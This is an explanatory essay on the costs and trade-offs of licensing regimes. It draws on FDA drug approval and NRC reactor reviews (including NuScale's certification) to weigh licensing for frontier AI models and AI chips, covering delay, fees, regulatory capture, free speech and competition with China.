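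The FDA aims to complete a standard review in ten months. For an entirely new drug, the ten months begin only after a 60-day check that the application is complete, so the company waits about a year. Getting a drug from the laboratory to the pharmacy commonly takes 10 to 15 years, most of it spent on research and trials. A careful company would run some of those trials even if the law didn't require them, so it is hard to say how much of the time and money is due to licensing.

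### Six years for a reactor design

NuScale Power, which designs small reactors that could be built in a factory, spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labor preparing its first design application, according to a company statement on Business Wire. The application ran to 12,000 pages, with another 2 million pages of supporting material.

The NRC accepted NuScale's small modular reactor application for review in March 2017 and finished the safety review in August 2020, within the 42 months its staff had planned. It did not certify the design until January 2023, nearly six years after the review began (Fortune, 2023).

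NEI (2018), the nuclear industry's trade association, reported that NuScale expected the review to cost it $55 million to $65 million. It had already paid the NRC $12 million during eight years of discussions before it applied. Preparing the application therefore cost roughly seven times as much as getting it reviewed. The review bill was fairly normal, since six design certifications took NRC staff an average of 179,395 hours each. At the fiscal 2024 rate of $317 an hour, that comes to:

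179,395 × $317 ≈ $57 million

Building a plant with a certified reactor design still requires further permits or licenses, which can take 30 months or longer, according to Utility Dive. NuScale's first planned plant never received these approvals. The company and a group of Utah utilities canceled it in November 2023, after its expected cost had risen sharply.

In May 2025, President Trump ordered the NRC to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. In *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), he complained that the agency's hourly billing rewards long reviews and told it to cap the fees so that slow reviews would cost it money. He also pointed out that only two of the reactors it had authorized since 1978 had entered commercial operation.

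Those two reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, are weak evidence against the NRC because most of the delay and expense came after it licensed them in 2012. They began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024 and cost more than $30 billion.

NRC reviews have become faster. The agency reviewed TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming in 18 months instead of the scheduled 27, according to its *Licensing Efficiencies*. It also approved a second NuScale design after 22 months, in the same month that Trump signed the order, so some of the improvement predates the order. New hearing rules published in November 2026 put the most complex contested cases on an 18-month schedule, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026).

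The NRC is losing staff at the same time. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that those leaving were "the very senior, most experienced folks", according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. Power Magazine's *How Trump’s EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026) reports that NRC chairman Ho Nieh denied the agency was rushing its work. Finding out whether the faster reviews missed anything will take years of operating experience.

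### What delay costs and what it buys

The best evidence on delay comes from drug licensing. In the early 1970s, the pharmacologist William Wardell showed that many new medicines reached patients in Britain years before patients in the United States, a gap he called the "drug lag". The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 drug law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half, and that patients lost more from this than they gained from being spared useless drugs. Critics replied that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and also fell in other countries.

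An agency can easily overlook the harm from delay because the people harmed are hard to identify. An official who approves a harmful drug may have to explain the decision to Congress, but few people hear about the patients who died while a beneficial drug awaited approval.

The lag did spare Americans some bad drugs. The FDA never approved practolol, a heart medicine that Britain allowed in 1970 and largely withdrew about five years later because it damaged some patients' eyes and abdominal lining.

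Since 1992, drug companies have paid the FDA fees that let it hire more reviewers, and in return the agency works to deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the resulting faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew at about 56,000 years at most, well below the gain.

The same year, however, Daniel Carpenter and two co-authors found that drugs the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to be withdrawn later or given a severe warning for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If Carpenter's team was right, a deadline is risky when an agency lacks the staff to meet it, which is a reason to worry about the NRC.

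Requiring approval also produces knowledge about which products work. After 1962, the FDA had outside experts re-examine drugs that it had cleared on safety alone. By 1984 it had concluded that about 1,050 of some 3,400 products were not effective, including many that doctors had been prescribing for decades.

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) bases its case on the information that regulation makes companies produce. It cites the legal scholar Amy Kapczynski, who argues that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. AI companies similarly have little reason to publish unflattering findings about their products. Requiring evidence before a model could be sold would force them to produce it, including evidence that the model does what they claim. Red teaming doesn't show whether a model does what its maker claims, because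 it looks only for failures.

The argument is good, but it supports a narrower system than many licensing advocates want. AI Now thinks FDA-style review fits finished applications best, because a tool that screens job applicants, for example, has a definite purpose to test against. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance. Requiring documentation without letting the regulator refuse approval would also produce some of the evidence, though a company has less reason to be thorough if it can sell the product anyway.

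### A new leader every seven weeks

The lead on Epoch AI's index of model capability, which combines many test results, changed hands 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change about six times during a ten-month FDA review and about eleven times during an 18-month reactor review. Even the 30 days that the government can ask for under the voluntary federal review of 2026 is more than half of the median leader's time at the top.

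Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's outgoing AI adviser, told the Financial Times in July 2026 that a central regulator would throw "sand in the gears" because developers would have to hire lawyers before releasing anything. He also said there would be no "FDA for AI" under President Trump, according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

The seven-week figure makes the problem look worse than it is, because a model that loses the lead remains useful and customers keep paying for it. If every leading developer had to wait equally long, none would fall behind the others, although their users would get each improvement later. An agency could also do much of its work while the model is still training, as in Salvador's scheme.

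No agency could fully review every update at this pace. It would have to approve a developer's procedures, or a family of models, and examine only large changes individually. Drug law makes a similar distinction. A company that wants to change an approved drug usually files a supplement to its original application, and the FDA charges no application fee for supplements.

Some licensing delays would do harm. A model that is good at finding software flaws can help companies fix them, and those flaws stay open while the companies wait for it. Giving trusted defenders early access reduces this harm, but someone has to choose who gets it.

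### Who can afford a license?

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate in 2023 for an agency that would license AI development above a certain scale, and Microsoft lobbied for licensing too. Both companies could easily pay for lawyers and tests that a new competitor might struggle to afford. AI Now is sympathetic to the FDA's approach but calls the FDA a clear example of how regulatory hurdles reduce competition.

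A rough calculation shows how much the details matter. At 40 percent utilization, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs takes about 69 million hours of H100 time. If a developer rents the chips for $2 an hour, the run costs:

69 million × $2 ≈ $140 million

The FDA's application fee would add about 3 percent to the cost of the training run, and the average NRC design review would add about 40 percent. Preparing an application like NuScale's would cost more than three times as much as the run. Fees would be a minor problem for most frontier developers, but the amount of evidence required could determine which developers stay in the business.

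The usual reply is to exempt everyone below a size threshold. Universities and most startups never train with 10²⁶ FLOPs, so they would not have to apply. Drug regulators also charge smaller companies less. A small generic-drug firm pays the FDA $192,729 a year and a large one $1,927,291, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*.

Exemptions do little for a challenger training its first model just above the threshold. Waiving its fee would help, but it would still have to produce the evidence required for a license. The government could help more by running standard tests itself. A generous exemption also reduces safety, because developers need less compute each year to reach the same capability, so some dangerous models would end up below the threshold.

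### Who influences the regulator?

An agency is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to regulate. AI Now cites a 2022 estimate that company fees pay for 65 percent of the FDA's work, though that figure fits the drug program better than the whole agency. The FDA negotiates the fees with industry every five years and reports to companies on how it spends the money.

People also move between agencies and the companies they regulate. Scott Gottlieb joined the board of the drug company Pfizer within four months of announcing that he would resign as FDA commissioner. The prospect of such a job gives officials a reason to stay on good terms with companies, though taking one doesn't prove that an official did the company a favor. A strict ban on these moves would make it harder for an agency to hire people who understand the technology, because most of them work in the industry.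 AI Now points out that an AI regulator would have a further conflict of interest, because it would probably have to rent computing power for its tests from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which sell their own models.

Congress could reduce the first problem by paying for reviews with taxes. But industry would still have influence without a licensing agency. Zuckerberg, Musk and Sacks reportedly spoke to Trump just before he postponed his executive order on AI, and no agency was involved.

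The Cato Institute is more worried about politicians, and expects a licensing agency to punish companies the administration dislikes. It considers this especially dangerous for a product that people use to express themselves. Its main example comes from the present system, which has no formal license. By Cato's account, the White House used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic shut the models down because it could not enforce the ban. Cato also says that the government relied on verbal evidence and that the company had to negotiate privately to get the controls lifted.

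Cato opposes FDA-style approval, which it calls deeply flawed. But it considers the informal system worse, since the FDA must at least give technical reasons and allow appeals. It wants Congress to write a law limited to significant risks, with published criteria and oversight of the regulator. So Cato and many supporters of licensing agree on the procedure, even if they would disagree about how many models it should cover.

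A law requiring a license to publish model weights could face a First Amendment challenge. American courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission before someone publishes. In 1999, a federal appeals panel ruled that the government could not require the mathematician Daniel Bernstein to get an export license before publishing encryption source code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. Model weights are harder to describe as speech than source code, because no person writes or reads them. A license requirement based on a model's ability to break into computers would be easier to defend than one based on the opinions in its output.

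### Would China get ahead?

Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, critics quoted by the AI Now Institute, warn that licensing could cause the United States to lose its lead in AI. Trump gave a similar reason when he postponed his order. An American license would delay American developers, while Chinese developers would have to wait for one only if they wanted to sell in the United States.

How much of its lead the United States would lose depends on whether developers need a license to train a model or to release it. A developer waiting for permission to release a model can already use it internally and train the next one, so a delay of several weeks would reduce its sales more than it would slow its research. Requiring a license to begin training could slow the research itself. Security conditions might even protect the American lead, since they could stop a competitor from catching up at once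 by stealing a model's weights.

Since 2023, China has also required companies to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering many generative AI services to the public. The rules largely concern political content, and Chinese developers have continued to improve their models under them. This is some evidence that a country can review AI products and still compete, though it doesn't show how fast Chinese developers would have moved without the rules.

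### Chips are cheaper to license than models

Chip licensing spreads its administrative costs over many identical chips. If a review cost $57 million, like the average reactor design review, and Nvidia sold a million of the chips, the review would add $57 to the cost of each. That is about 0.15 percent of the $37,500 price per chip in the smuggling deal with Russia. An AI developer that releases several models a year, by contrast, would face a new review for each unless the agency approved them as a family.

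Few companies design or make AI chips, and regulating hardware raises much weaker free-speech objections than regulating a chatbot. The US Bureau of Industry and Security aims to decide export applications within 90 days. The larger burdens are lost sales and disruption to designers with no connection to the problem the controls address, such as a Singaporean company that needs approval to ship a car chip.

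Having few license holders makes some of the other problems worse. Nvidia can lobby BIS and Congress with resources no smaller designer has. BIS's list of approved designers favors firms it already knows. Production quotas based on past output would protect TSMC from new competitors.

The costs would spread to many more organizations, including universities, if governments also restricted the holding of chips, as MIRI's draft treaty would.
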